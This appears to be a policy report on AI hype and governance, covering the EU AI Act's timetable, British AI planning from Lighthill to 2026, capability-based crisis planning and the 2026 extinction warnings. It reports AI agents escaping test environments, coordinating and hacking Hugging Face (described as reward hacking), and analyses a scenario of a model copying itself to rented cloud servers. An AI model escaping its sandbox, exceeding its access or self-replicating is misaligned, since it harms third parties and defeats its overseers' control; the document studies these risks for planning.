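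CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, the longer report accompanying the think tank's guide, put the EU's announced investment at over €200 billion, with €150 billion to come from companies. Shrishak and Birhane are right that the public should see the evidence for spending on this scale. But data centres can also run existing, ordinary AI products, so the plan doesn't depend entirely on AGI. The bigger risk is that Europe builds more capacity than its businesses want, given how slowly they have adopted AI.

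### Rules for general-purpose models

The EU's main protection, the AI Act, predates the 2025 forecast. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their use, banning a few uses, such as scoring citizens for their social behaviour, and imposing duties on "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. A general-purpose model, which can write a poem or a computer virus, fits badly into this scheme because it has no fixed use.

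EU governments had begun working on this gap by late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, and ChatGPT's success made it urgent. In 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the makers of such models, while France, Germany and Italy, which had promising AI companies, pushed for self-regulation instead. The compromise of December 2023 set binding rules for the models themselves. Every developer must document its model and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

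This design is reasonable because the duties apply whether human-level AI arrives in 2026 or 2050, and the Commission can change the threshold as the technology changes. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, since developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation, but officials can measure it before anyone agrees on what counts as human reasoning.

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts were to start on different dates.

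| Part of the AI Act | Original start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025 | Started on time |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Started on time |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Started on time |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
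| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

### Why the high-risk duties slipped

On 3 July 2025 the heads of 44 large European companies asked von der Leyen to pause the AI Act for two years, according to CGTN's *Top European companies urge European Commission to halt AI Act* (2025), which cited the Financial Times. They said unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's place in the global AI race. The EU AI Champions Initiative, which organised their letter, was also behind companies' promise to invest €150 billion. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause. But on 19 November the Commission proposed one for the high-risk duties only, in a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. Companies eventually got a 16-month delay for uses such as hiring.

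This sequence suggests that lobbying mattered, but the delay also had a practical reason. Companies were supposed to show that they complied by following detailed European technical standards, and the standards were late. Without them, a firm selling recruitment software would have had to guess what the law meant by appropriate accuracy, for example. 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (July 2025), signed by supporters of the Act, argued that industry was mainly responsible for holding up the standards on which its request for a delay relied. The charge is plausible because companies supply many of the experts who write such standards, but drafting common rules for everything from exam marking to border control would have been slow in any case.

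The United States also put pressure on the EU, threatening sanctions if it did not weaken its digital laws, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter* (2025), which urged von der Leyen that September to stand firm. As negotiations on the Omnibus neared their final stage in 2026, Amnesty International's *Open Letter* objected that the proposal went far beyond the technical changes the Commission had promised. In June 2026, seven large technology firms, including Airbus and Siemens, set up a lobby group with direct access to von der Leyen to press for faster deregulation, according to The Next Web's *Europe's biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*.

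Nobody outside the Commission can say how much weight each of these had. But the Commission was as enthusiastic about AI in November 2025 as it had been in May, so officials did not postpone the duties because they had stopped believing in the technology. If anything, high expectations helped the case for delay, because the companies argued that Europe would lose the race. Joly describes this fear of lagging behind, and here it weakened protection while enthusiasm for AI was still high.

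Lobbyists also opposed the rules for general-purpose models, but with less success. The Commission had asked independent experts to write a code of practice explaining how developers could meet their duties, and companies tried to weaken or stop it in the weeks before its publication. In ALLAI's *Open Letter*, other experts urged von der Leyen to resist. The code came out in July 2025, and the duties took effect on schedule the next month.

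As a result, the EU kept its timetable for the most powerful models and delayed protection against more familiar harms. Such harms had already been severe in the Netherlands, where the tax authority used a risk-scoring system to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, some of whom lost their homes. The EU's choice only partly resembles misdirected preparation. No one has identified any money or staff diverted from the high-risk rules to the rules for powerful models, and European law on discrimination and data protection still applies to a biased hiring system. A short delay with a fixed end date is defensible when the standards are missing, but a second delay in 2027 would be much harder to defend.

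### Enforcement, and the investigations reported in December 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawmakers had set that date two years earlier, so it was not a response to the speech or to any incident. They had also given developers a year when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet penalize violations.

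Incidents seem to have influenced staffing. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical ability to enforce its rules. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees these rules, had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. On 31 July 2026, two days before the powers took effect, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission was setting up a further team of 38.

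Forty safety specialists are a cheap precaution. At an assumed €150,000 each per year, the unit costs €6 million a year and pays for itself if it has a 0.6% chance each year of preventing a €1 billion loss. Someone who thinks human-level AI is decades away could still accept that, because today's models can already help people attack computer systems. It is harder to know whether 40 people can judge the work of companies that have far more staff and understand their own models best. The signatories' worry about the Commission's judgement is especially relevant here, since the Commission will have to decide whether a developer's safety claims are true.

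That may happen soon. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. After those disclosures, the Commission began asking both companies how they contain and test their models, as Euronews had reported by mid-October. The Commission had the legal power to follow up because lawmakers had created it in 2024, before anyone knew which incidents would come.

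The AI Act may not fully cover these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests in question. The Commission could reply that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, that an agent which breaks into somebody else's computer is operating in those conditions, and that developers must manage systemic risks throughout a model's life. If these lawyers are right, the Commission can fine a developer over a model it sells but has little power over one that escapes before its release.

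## Britain's planning for AI, from the Lighthill report to the 2026 capabilities assessment

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, and its governments have changed their minds about AI more often than most. They cut research in the 1970s after the field failed to deliver what it had promised, paid for a revival in the 1980s because they feared falling behind Japan, and in 2023 invited other countries to discuss whether the most advanced systems could cause a catastrophe. Officials now have a national risk assessment, a set of scenarios for AI in 2030 and a test of the country's emergency capabilities. The risk assessment and the capabilities test are better suited to floods and power cuts than to an AI system that escapes from its developer.

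### Lighthill and the cuts of the 1970s

In 1958, before his 1965 forecast, Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. Neither prediction had come true by 1968.

The University of Edinburgh was Britain's leading centre for AI when the Science Research Council, which funded academic science, asked James Lighthill to review the field. Lighthill, a mathematician best known for his work on fluids, wrote in his 1973 report that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised" (quoted in Galanos, 2023, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, an Edinburgh doctoral thesis). He supported work on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain, but saw little value in the general-purpose robots that were meant to link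 the two.

Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to consider. A chess position typically allows about 35 moves. Looking four moves ahead means checking about 1.5 million sequences, and looking eight ahead means more than 2 trillion. A program that worked on a toy problem could therefore fail on a real one.

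Galanos found that academic politics also contributed to the cuts, which are usually attributed to disappointment after hype. Jim Howe, an Edinburgh AI researcher, recalled that the council ordered the review after hearing how badly the senior staff there were getting on. Donald Michie, one of them, later called the damage to their work "an outrage". The historian Daniel Crevier writes that leading British groups were nearly dismantled and researchers left for the United States. Geoffrey Hinton began his doctorate at Edinburgh in the year the council commissioned the review. He could not find a job afterwards and left for North America, where his work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible.

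Lighthill was right that researchers had promised too much and that the combinatorial explosion was a serious obstacle. But missed predictions are weak evidence that a whole field is worthless, and keeping a few small groups going would have cost little. There was no dangerous AI to guard against in 1973, but Britain lost some of the people who could have told later ministers which claims to believe.

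Britain's cuts were also unrepresentative of the field as a whole. American researchers were turning to expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules, for tasks such as medical diagnosis. Galanos concludes that the "AI winter" of the 1970s was confined to one region.

### The Alvey programme

Funding for AI returned in the early 1980s because of competition from Japan, which had announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason and hold conversations. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had pioneered expert systems, told a committee of the US Congress that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable" and urged a national response. The book he wrote on the subject with Pamela McCorduck sold about half a million copies, by her account. She also recalled that some researchers accused them of writing it to increase Feigenbaum's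 research budget.

Britain responded with the Alvey programme, which began in 1983 and was named after John Alvey, the telecoms engineer who chaired the committee that proposed it. The government put in about £200 million over five years and industry about £150 million. The money paid for work on chips, software engineering, better ways for people to use computers, and "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a phrase that mostly meant AI but avoided a term the Lighthill report had made awkward.

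Galanos found that when enthusiasm for AI fell again around 1990, researchers in Britain and elsewhere in Europe again kept the term "AI" out of their applications and publications while continuing closely related work. An official who tracked the field by that term would have thought the research had stopped.

The official evaluation found that Alvey had met many of its technical aims and taught companies and universities to work together, but had not made Britain's computer industry competitive. Japan's project ended in 1992 without the dominance that Feigenbaum had feared. The alarm was largely mistaken, but some of the spending was useful because it trained people and rebuilt research groups, which would have been worth doing even without a race. Joly's fear of lagging behind had restored the funding that was cut out of disappointment, but neither fear nor disappointment was a good guide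 to how much AI research Britain needed.

### What researchers told Galanos

Between 2017 and 2019, when enthusiasm was rising again, Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain. They disagreed about what AI was, and some doubted that anyone could define it. Many complained that hype made people expect or fear more than researchers could deliver, but many also admitted they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funding. One chapter recounts how the government's list of favoured technologies grew from seven to eight during a train journey, as an example of how chance meetings shape funding.

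These interviews support van Lente's account of how promises turn into requirements. They also show that some of the people making the promises know they are exaggerating. Interviews with twenty-five people cannot show how common this exaggeration is, and academics competing for grants may behave differently from engineers at a rich company. Still, an official should probably be more skeptical of claims in a funding bid than of the same researcher's answer to a technical question.

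Galanos also argues that hype moves from one group to another instead of simply fading, and that people without technical expertise, such as celebrities and policymakers, have influenced public ideas of AI more than specialists have. He observes in his 2022 thesis that governments had come to see AI as a narrow technical field with little connection to the old ambition of replicating intelligence. Within two years, the British government was discussing that ambition again.

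### From Bletchley to the AI Security Institute

On 1 and 2 November 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted politicians, researchers and company executives at Bletchley Park. The EU and more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak also launched what ThePrint called the world's first AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a taskforce that ministers had given £100 million earlier that year.

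The institute tests powerful models and studies how they fail. Companies give it access voluntarily, and it cannot order them to fix the problems it finds. It still restores some of the expertise that the government lost after 1973, so ministers can ask their own scientists about a company's claim instead of relying on the company.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on threats such as cyber attacks, weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and ministers wanted to present AI as a source of growth. Critics saw a retreat from everyday harms. The complaint was fair about bias, which another part of government needed to take on, but the institute continued to test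 for dangerous capabilities. It has now served three prime ministers, which fits Bakker and Budde's conclusion that institutions help expectations survive a change of mood.

Legislation has made less progress. After Labour won the 2024 election, it said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. *From Sunak to Starmer* (Nover) reports that the government dropped the promised bill from the King's Speech, which sets out its legislative plans, at the last minute and for undisclosed reasons. Ministers put it off again in 2025. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) reports that the speech of 13 May 2026 had no AI bill either. According to law firm DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), the government chose to deal with AI through reforms to particular sectors, including powers to let firms test new products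 under supervision.

The UK government moved faster to promote AI. By early 2026, according to its *AI Opportunities Action Plan One Year On*, it had committed £2 billion to increase the country's computing capacity twentyfold by 2030 and up to £500 million to back British AI companies. It had also designated five zones where data centres would get quicker approval.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister later that year, inherited an institute that had expertise but no basis in law. On 12 October 2026 his government announced new measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), including adjustments to existing laws and a new way of responding to incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called advanced AI a question of national security and democratic power,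 but Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, asked whether the pledges went far enough. Four days before the announcement, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, had reported that the government was struggling to agree which risks its rules should address. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, thought the institute kept Britain in touch with the leading AI powers but was in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason not to call for laws they oppose.

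### How the national risk assessment leaves out advanced AI

Britain plans for emergencies using the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document with a public version called the National Risk Register. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, a July 2026 progress report, each risk belongs to a department, which writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that is still plausible. The department estimates how likely that scenario is in the next two to five years and how much harm it would do, and panels of outside experts check these estimates. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials score likelihood from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning a chance above 25%, and assess seven kinds of impact.

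This works well for floods, which have long records. In a 2026 paper on planning for AI crises, Mengesha and colleagues point out that the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with a yearly likelihood below 1 in 100,000. The Cabinet Office's window is two to five years. The difference may arise because officials, in recent editions, have looked two years ahead for deliberate attacks and five for accidents and natural hazards. An AI system that escapes doesn't fit either category neatly, since it could behave like an attacker even if nobody intended the harm.

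The likelihood limit alone should not exclude AI. In the 2022 tournament that also covered the Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Spread evenly over 78 years, this is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or five times the limit. The AI experts' estimate of 3% is about 1 in 2,600 a year. Neither group had a track record of forecasting extinction. Much of the risk they estimated may lie decades ahead, so the two-year limit probably does more than the likelihood limit to exclude AI.

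However, if METR's latest doubling time held for another two years, the length of software tasks that the best models could handle would grow about a hundredfold. Officials could decide that a danger was outside their window and then see it arrive before the next full review.

The limits have a reasonable defence, since anyone can invent remote disasters and estimates of tiny probabilities are mostly guesses. But a limit on probability that ignores the size of the loss conflicts with the test of comparing expected savings with cost. Suppose a disaster would cost Britain £9 trillion, roughly three years of national output, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. A programme that reduced the loss by a tenth would be worth up to £9 million a year. At the same probability, a disaster that cost £9 million would justify spending almost nothing, so a single limit cannot suit both.

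The way officials classify AI is another obstacle. The assessment covers acute risks, meaning sudden events, whereas the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 slower problems, including the impacts of AI. In February 2026 Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, was asked in Parliament whether the next risk register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. He replied that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk and that the technology department's separate AI risk register included loss of control, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So officials had considered the danger, but in a document outside the main system for emergency planning.

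The classification suits AI's gradual effects, such as job losses and the spread of faked videos, but not a sudden event such as a model breaking out of a laboratory. The register published in July 2026 added seven risks, including interference in democratic processes, according to Defence Online (2026). The Cabinet Office's list of the additions doesn't include an AI system acting outside human control. The Cabinet Office also says that officials are reviewing the method so that they consider several scenarios for each risk, with changes from 2027. This would meet one of the Covid-19 Inquiry's criticisms, but it would not help with AI if the time limit still excluded it.

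### Five versions of 2030

Scenarios give the government a better tool for thinking about uncertain futures. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updated a set that officials had first developed in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts and published in April 2025. The office did not intend the scenarios as forecasts and gave them no probabilities.

Officials built the original scenarios from five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how well countries would cooperate. They described two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed those that made no sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative. The 2026 version treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty.

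| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | Control and misuse | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of mental tasks | Defences contain most harm | Losses in certain roles and sectors |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Attackers generally outpace defenders | Considerable losses |
| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most mental tasks | Mostly secure, with shared international standards | Some losses, many new jobs |
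| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Systems generally safe | Widespread losses |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all mental tasks | Systems hide their goals and resist control | Widespread losses |

These scenarios are useful for testing a policy. A ministry planning to retrain office workers could ask whether its scheme would cope with Transformation Economy and whether it would waste money in Slow Burn. Using them also avoids the mistake in von der Leyen's speech, because planners don't have to settle on a single date.

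The scenarios lean towards continued progress, though. Even in Slow Burn, AI keeps improving until about 2028 and ends up considerably more capable than in 2026. No scenario has companies withdrawing AI on a large scale because it proved unreliable. This is defensible given the progress of 2026. The scenarios drew on METR's February time horizon for the best model, and that figure had more than doubled by November. The delay between writing and publishing is a bigger weakness, since the first set was about two years old when it came out.

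The scenarios describe a world in which the British government does not intervene. They help officials imagine a crisis, but someone still has to work out who would do what in one.

### What the 2026 capabilities assessment tested

The National Capabilities Assessment examines whether the government could respond to emergencies. In 2026 officials reviewed all 23 of the government's response capabilities against worst-case planning assumptions. For the first time, a dedicated team also "red-teamed" the results, looking for faults as an opponent would. The Government Office for Science supported the work. A separate assessment of local emergency services covered areas such as evacuation, flooding, animal disease, telecoms and cyber attacks.

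This was a sensible response after Britain discovered in 2020 that it was much less ready than it had believed. It also covers some consequences of an AI disaster without mentioning AI. If an AI-assisted attack cut off the electricity, hospitals would need the same generators as they would after a storm. But generators don't help anyone find copies of a stolen model or decide who may order a cloud company to delete them. The planning assumptions come from the national risk assessment, so if the assessment leaves out a danger, the capabilities needed to deal with it may never be identified or tested.

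The Cabinet Office says the government is acting on the assessment's "systemic findings", but it has not published them. Parliament therefore cannot tell whether the red team found serious or minor problems, though secrecy is understandable when hostile states might exploit the weaknesses.

### Capability-based planning, step by step

Mengesha and colleagues propose filling this gap with capability-based planning, in which a government lists many possible crises and then identifies the abilities that most of them would require. The US military and emergency planners have used the method for decades, but Mengesha and colleagues argue that nobody has seriously applied it to AI.

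When the United States wrote 15 national planning scenarios in the 2000s, 12 were about terrorism, which skewed its list of capabilities. To avoid this kind of bias, Mengesha and colleagues built a grid for each of four dangers: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological weapons made with AI's help, and AI-assisted cyber attacks. A grid has three questions, each with two possible answers, which gives eight boxes. For loss of control, the questions are whether a few actors or many have the capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself repeatedly. The team looked for a published scenario to fit each box and chose the most severe where several fitted. The paper gives the size of the resulting library as both 28 and 29 scenarios.

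The team then listed 65 government capabilities. Each pairs an action with something to act on, such as "contain" with "computing power". Raters ask three yes-or-no questions about each capability in each scenario:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government use it in time without having prepared?
- Would the response fail without it?

They also score effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. Effectiveness ranges from no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis. Side effects range from nothing beyond the money and effort spent to lasting harm, or harm to people who faced little of the original danger. Raters write down their reasons before they choose a score.

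Finally, a government picks a decision rule and counts the share of scenarios in which each capability passes it.

| Rule | What a capability must do to pass |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Meet a need, with effectiveness of at least 2 and side effects of 2 or less |
| Decisive-only | Score 3 for effectiveness, with side effects of 2 or less |
| Do-no-harm | Score at least 2 for effectiveness, with side effects of 1 |
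| Load-bearing | Score at least 2 for effectiveness and have no substitute |
| Worst-case | Pass the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens human existence |

None of the rules uses a probability, so a minister who expects Take-Off and one who expects Slow Burn can look at the same ratings and may want to buy the same thing.

### A model that copies itself to rented computers

Mengesha and colleagues mention a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers, which is less fanciful than it once was. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests coordinated, gained unauthorised internet access and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents acted outside their test, though this is not the same as a model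 setting up lasting copies of itself.

This example uses invented details and ratings to show how the method would handle such an escape. On day 0, a model at an American company copies itself to a cloud provider. On day 1, the company notices and tells the British government. By day 4, there are copies on computers in several countries, and shutting down one provider no longer stops them.

A rater first finds the earliest moment when the government could sensibly act. The need exists on day 0, but no official knows about it then, so the rater scores effectiveness on day 1. To judge whether the government could improvise, the rater then looks at day 3, the last moment before the action loses much of its effect.

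| Capability | Effectiveness | Response fails without it | Side effects | Possible by day 3 without preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order cloud companies to shut down the copies | 3 | Yes | 2, as some innocent customers lose service | No |
| Put one department in charge | 2 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Warn the public | 1 | No | 2, because of alarm | Yes |

Ordering a shutdown and naming a lead department both pass the no-regret and load-bearing rules. Only the shutdown passes the decisive-only rule, and only the lead department passes do-no-harm. The public warning fails every rule, though it might pass in another scenario, such as one where the copies were defrauding people.

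The shutdown needs legal as well as technical preparation. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations quickly if an event threatens serious damage to people, the environment or national security. A model that had so far only rented computers might not meet that test, and British regulations could not compel a provider abroad. The Cabinet Office has asked for views on a review of the Act, which is a chance to settle the legal question before an emergency. To shut down computers in other countries, officials would need agreements with those governments and the phone numbers of people who can act at night.

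### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Rating all 65 against 28 scenarios would involve 1,820 pairs, or 9,100 judgements per rater with five ratings for each pair. The researchers did most of the rating themselves and also tried using language models as raters.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios and containing a model already in use passed in 32%. Coordination was useful in almost every scenario but rarely ended a crisis by itself.

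Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the ranking stays stable in a full exercise, a government could act before agreeing on how much risk to accept. But part of the stability comes from the rules themselves. Any capability that passes decisive-only or do-no-harm automatically passes no-regret, so similar rankings are to be expected. The overlap doesn't guarantee agreement, though, since decisive-only gave a different result.

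The finding about loss of control is more worrying. Some of these scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, and the response would fail if any one were missing. If each of the 12 worked 90% of the time, independently, all of them would work together only 28% of the time. The gap between what was needed and what a government could improvise was also largest for loss of control, at 62%, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber attacks. Health agencies and cyber security centres already exist, but no agency has much practice at containing an AI system. These figures come from a small team's judgements about events that have never happened, so the order of the dangers is more credible than the percentages.

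### Who chooses the scenarios

Capability-based planning doesn't use the probability of a disaster, so hype that inflates that probability from 5% to 50% doesn't change the result. But the method counts every scenario equally, so hype can still change the result by affecting which scenarios go into the library. If 20 of 28 scenarios assume very fast progress, a capability useful only in those 20 passes in 71% of the library, and one useful only in the other eight passes in 29%. If only eight scenarios assumed very fast progress, the ranking would be reversed, even though nothing about the world had changed.

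Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of scenarios in their library acts as a hidden weighting. The scenarios fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn, and only about 14% of them fit Slow Burn at all. This skew comes partly from the design. In the grid for loss of control, half the boxes require AI to have improved itself repeatedly, so a possibility that a sceptic might put at 5% gets half the weight. Picking the most severe scenario for each box adds to the skew.

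People who write AI crisis scenarios tend to be worried about AI crises. Chan and colleagues, who want governments to prepare now for a sudden acceleration of AI research, include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which gain if ministers believe their technology is about to transform the world. But the group also includes independent academics such as Hinton and Bengio, and its first recommendation is that companies should report how much of their research AI now does. Those reports would help a government whether or not research is about to accelerate, because they might show that progress was slowing.

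A wider objection is that expert planning can make one future look inevitable. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) is a study of 31 prominent texts about AI by enthusiasts, people who fear disaster and critics of both. The three researchers argue that confident claims about what AI will do leave less room for democratic choice. The texts were mostly short pieces for general readers, and the study doesn't measure their effect on officials. But people come to expect what they rehearse, so a library of 28 crises could still make a future look inevitable to a ministry, even though it gives no probabilities.

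The remedy is to let people challenge the choice of scenarios. A government could ask people who expect slow progress to write a third of the scenario library, publish as much of it as security allows, and calculate separate rankings for each of the Government Office for Science's five futures. There would be a strong case for funding abilities that rank highly in both Slow Burn and Take-Off. Those that matter only in Take-Off might still be worth buying, but ministers would have to debate how likely that future is and how much the abilities cost, as they would for any other insurance. The method ranks abilities without estimating their cost, so it cannot replace a comparison of expected savings with cost.

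This argument hardly matters for measures that cost almost nothing, such as naming a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis. That would help even if AI advances slowly, because criminals would still misuse ordinary models. Yet Mengesha and colleagues found in 2026 that no institution was responsible for working out, across departments, which capabilities an AI crisis would require.

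## The extinction warnings of autumn 2026, and whether they were a sales pitch

Britain's emergency planners had left the escape of an AI system to a separate register, but in September 2026 a warning about the dangers of AI reached a far larger audience. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views within two days.

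Coxon added that this was "not a marketing stunt", but many commentators thought it worked like one. Governments had a harder version of the problem posed by von der Leyen's forecast, because the companies whose staff were raising the alarm stood to gain if people believed their technology was that powerful.

### What the researchers and company leaders said

Coxon's former colleagues supported him. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another safety lead at Anthropic, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

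Other researchers gave higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined the call for a slowdown (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably.

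Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier departures or joint statements of this kind since 2023, including Geoffrey Hinton's exit from Google. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's timing was better, because most Americans had turned against new data centres by then. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so a government can't judge whether Coxon was right from the size of his audience.

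### The July incident

The main incident behind the alarm was the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. That month, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

*Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most sceptical account of what happened. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve breaking into deliberately flawed software inside sealed virtual machines. It had trained the models to be highly persistent, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks with too little supervision. When some tasks seemed impossible, the models kept going and eventually exploited real flaws in software outside the test.

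Hattiangadi and colleagues call this "reward hacking", doing a task in a way the designers did not intend, and note that robot vacuum cleaners have done it too. They object to saying that the models "went rogue" because the phrase suggests that the models had intentions and shifts blame away from OpenAI.

They are right that OpenAI was responsible. But Hugging Face suffered a real attack whether or not the models had intentions. The incident is good evidence that a careless company can temporarily lose control of capable agents. It is much weaker evidence for the extinction warnings, because extinction would require systems that people could not shut down and that could defeat every defence.

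### The case that the warnings were a pitch

The best sceptical argument is that a warning can be sincere and still advertise the product, "intentional or not", as Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Customers will assume that an AI capable of ending civilisation can also handle their email. Serazio notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both considering selling shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Richard Seymour similarly argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that such warnings present the work to the public as supremely important and in need of enormous investment.

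A selfish investor who believes an AI company's product is powerful and might kill everyone has a reason to pay more for its shares. Extinction would kill the investor with or without the shares, but if humanity survived, only shareholders would receive the profits.

Lee Vinsel applied his term "criti-hype" to outside critics, but the writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses it for companies that exaggerate their own dangers to promote themselves. Vinsel's original meaning fits the journalists who repeated the percentages without asking where they came from.

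Another objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) made this argument more than a year earlier. Hanna and Bender consider AGI a vague term that lets executives promise to solve problems such as homelessness or climate change later, while avoiding responsibility for what they do now. They advise readers who hear about the promise or threat of AGI to ask which social problems the speaker wants to paper over. The question is sensible, but the answer cannot show whether the technology is dangerous. Their description of chatbots as good at one thing, predicting words, also looks much weaker now that similar systems have reached gold-medal standard in mathematics.

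The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, objects to journalists treating the speakers as experts. He calls Coxon a junior researcher and says reporters assumed that people who build the technology must know best. In his view, the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and now seems to believe it. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, goes further, arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators.

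Sceptics also suspect the companies of wanting rules that only large firms can afford to follow, and they point to earlier alarms. In March 2023 an open letter signed by Musk and others called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, but the companies carried on and no catastrophe followed.

### Promises too distant to check

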